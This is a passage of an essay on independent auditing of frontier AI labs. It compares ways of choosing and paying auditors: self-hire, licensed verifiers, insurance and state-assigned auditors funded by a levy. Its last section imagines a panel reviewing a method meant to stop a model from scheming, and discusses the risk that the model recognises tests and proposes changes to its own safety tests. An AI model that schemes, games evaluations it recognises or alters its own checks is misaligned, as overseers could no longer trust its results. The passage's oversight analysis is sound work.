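- People wait for a time before moving between a lab and its auditor, in either direction. Recent lab employees can do narrow technical work under a lead auditor who has no such tie.
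- A separate body inspects the auditors and can take away their credentials.

The paper also proposes four levels of assurance. At the first, auditors spend weeks or a few months and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they gather direct evidence over several months, repeat some of the company's tests, and check that the model they examined is the one in use. They still assume the company is not actively deceiving them. At the two highest levels, auditors would test that assumption, but they do not yet have the methods to reach those levels.

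The authors estimate that a first-level audit costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000 and a second-level one $1 million or more. Donors committed about $71 million to METR in six months of 2026, enough to pay for dozens of second-level audits. Finding enough qualified people would probably be harder, because specialised evaluators employed only a few hundred full-time staff in total in January 2026.

Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that might carry out audits or benefit from them, including METR, Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance start-up. Fortune (2026) reports that the start-up also helps to fund AVERI, the institute that lead author Miles Brundage founded to promote such audits. These interests are a reason for caution about the paper's claim that the world needs more auditing, but they make its rules on auditors' shares and income more credible,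 because those rules would restrict the authors' own organisations.

Some governments have started to require or encourage audits. Illinois passed the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law, SB 315, requires the audits from 2028. A company can no longer decline a review once such a requirement applies to it.

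On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January. That is a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Brundage and colleagues had hoped that by the end of 2026 the industry would be moving away from auditors who depend financially on the companies they audit.

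### Who should choose and pay the auditors

The simplest system is for developers to hire their own reviewers. They have the money, they know which firms can handle secret material, and they need no new law. But a company can drop a strict reviewer and hire a lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate their securities and could shop around for a better rating. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, expects AI companies to do the same.

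Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, wants governments to license private verifiers. The government would set the safety outcomes, and verifiers would compete to find the best ways of checking them. Licensing would also create jobs for experts outside the labs. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that the public learned of the Hugging Face attack only because the companies involved chose to disclose it. They support the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would require the largest developers to retain licensed verifiers. Connecticut has already created a pilot scheme with up to five verifiers.

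Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes this model. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes the developer, the verifier and the standard-setter as three separate entities, so the verifier would not be employed by the developer. But Weil points out that under most of these proposals developers would still choose and pay their verifier, so competition would reward leniency. A government could revoke the licences of lenient verifiers, but identifying them would require much of the expertise that it lacks and that private verifiers were meant to supply.

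Weil would require developers to buy liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimated the danger would have to pay for the harm, so it would have a reason to hire strict evaluators. American fire insurers similarly backed an electrical testing laboratory in 1894, which became Underwriters Laboratories. Car insurers still fund crash tests.

This works much less well for the largest dangers. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Suppose an AI system has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of causing a loss that large, and its insurer has $10 billion to lose. The expected loss to the public is:

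$16 trillion × 0.0001 = $1.6 billion a year

The insurer's expected loss is only $1 million a year, because it would go bankrupt long before it had paid for all the damage. It would therefore have reason to consider only about 1/1,600 of the danger. Weil accepts that insurance cannot price such extreme risks. He wants public oversight of them, and argues that the precautions insurers demand against smaller accidents would also make catastrophes less likely.

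Insurers may not want the job either. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes standard exclusions for AI and a lack of the loss data insurers need to set prices. Weil replies that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before they had a record of losses. In an article from the Institute for Law & AI, an employee of the AI Underwriting Company asks whether insurers will spread good practice or merely help their customers avoid liability.

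The state could choose the auditors and pay them from a levy on all the labs. A field experiment in Gujarat, India, provides unusually direct evidence for this approach (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). Industrial plants there hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The researchers assigned auditors at random to some plants, paid them from a central fund and repeated some of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

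The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much random assignment would achieve alone. It is also easier to recheck an auditor's measurement of a chimney's emissions than a judgment about whether a model is scheming. And a government may have its own reasons to want a lenient audit, such as attracting a lab's investment or using the lab's models for defence. Still, an official needs less expertise to assign a qualified auditor than to audit a model. Given the Gujarat evidence, the most promising of these options for catastrophic risks is to have a public body assign auditors from a licensed list and pay them from a levy. Insurers could add a second check on smaller risks.

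### A panel for one result

Suppose a lab's AI agents develop a training method that seems to stop an unreleased model from scheming. The lab wants to use the method on the model's successor, which will do much of the next round of alignment research. The table shows one possible review.

| Task | Who does it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint the panel | A national academy of sciences; the lab can object to a member, with reasons, but cannot choose one | The lab cannot pick people who already agree with it |
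| Pay for it | A levy on all frontier labs, with fees fixed in advance | Nobody's pay depends on the verdict |
| Sit and vote | Two alignment researchers, a third-party evaluator, a statistician, an air-accident investigator, a retired judge and a public health official, none with shares in a lab | Four of the seven have no career in AI to protect |
| Set the agenda | The panel, after the academy invites public comments on a draft question | Neither the lab nor the academy can rule out an awkward option |
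| See the data | All seven members, at a secure site | Nobody has to vote on evidence they have not seen |
| Publish the report and any dissent | The academy; an arbitrator decides which redactions the lab can have | The lab can protect trade secrets but not its reputation |

Two more people help without voting. One, a researcher from the lab, explains how the agents worked. The other comes from a rival lab and holds shares in it, but serves under a published waiver because few other people understand the training method. The academy also pays a small team to look for ways the result could be wrong.

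The panel first asks for every experiment the agents ran, including the failures, and takes the records from a logging system the agents could not alter. The critics then write 3,000 new test situations, and the model does not scheme in any of them.

If these situations are independent of each other and typical of the model's future work, the panel can be 95% confident that the model schemes less than about once in 1,000 opportunities. (At exactly that rate, the chance of seeing no scheming in 3,000 tests is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%.) Like the limits physicists derived from the Moon's survival, this is an upper limit, not an estimate. If the model had a million such opportunities a year, a rate at that limit would mean about 1,000 acts of scheming a year.

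The critics also suspect that the model recognised many of the situations as tests. The alignment researchers disagree about how likely that is, and the statistician points out that the ceiling means little if the critics are right. The judge asks how much harm one act of scheming could do before the lab noticed. The air-accident investigator asks who at the lab has the authority to shut the model down at night.

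The panel votes 5 to 2 to let the lab use the method, on condition that people approve any change the new model proposes to its own safety tests. The two dissenters would wait for tests that the model cannot recognise. The lab asks the academy to remove the details of the training method and the entire dissent from the report. The arbitrator allows the academy to remove the details but requires it to state in the report that the majority relied on them. The arbitrator refuses the request to remove the dissent.

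The lab could complain that it would lose its lead over competitors during a three-month review. The academy could shorten the delay by appointing the panel when the research begins, which would also let its members object to a badly designed test before the agents had spent weeks on it. Unless a law requires the review, the lab would have to agree to these terms voluntarily. It should sign before the first experiment, when it does not yet know whether it will like the verdict.
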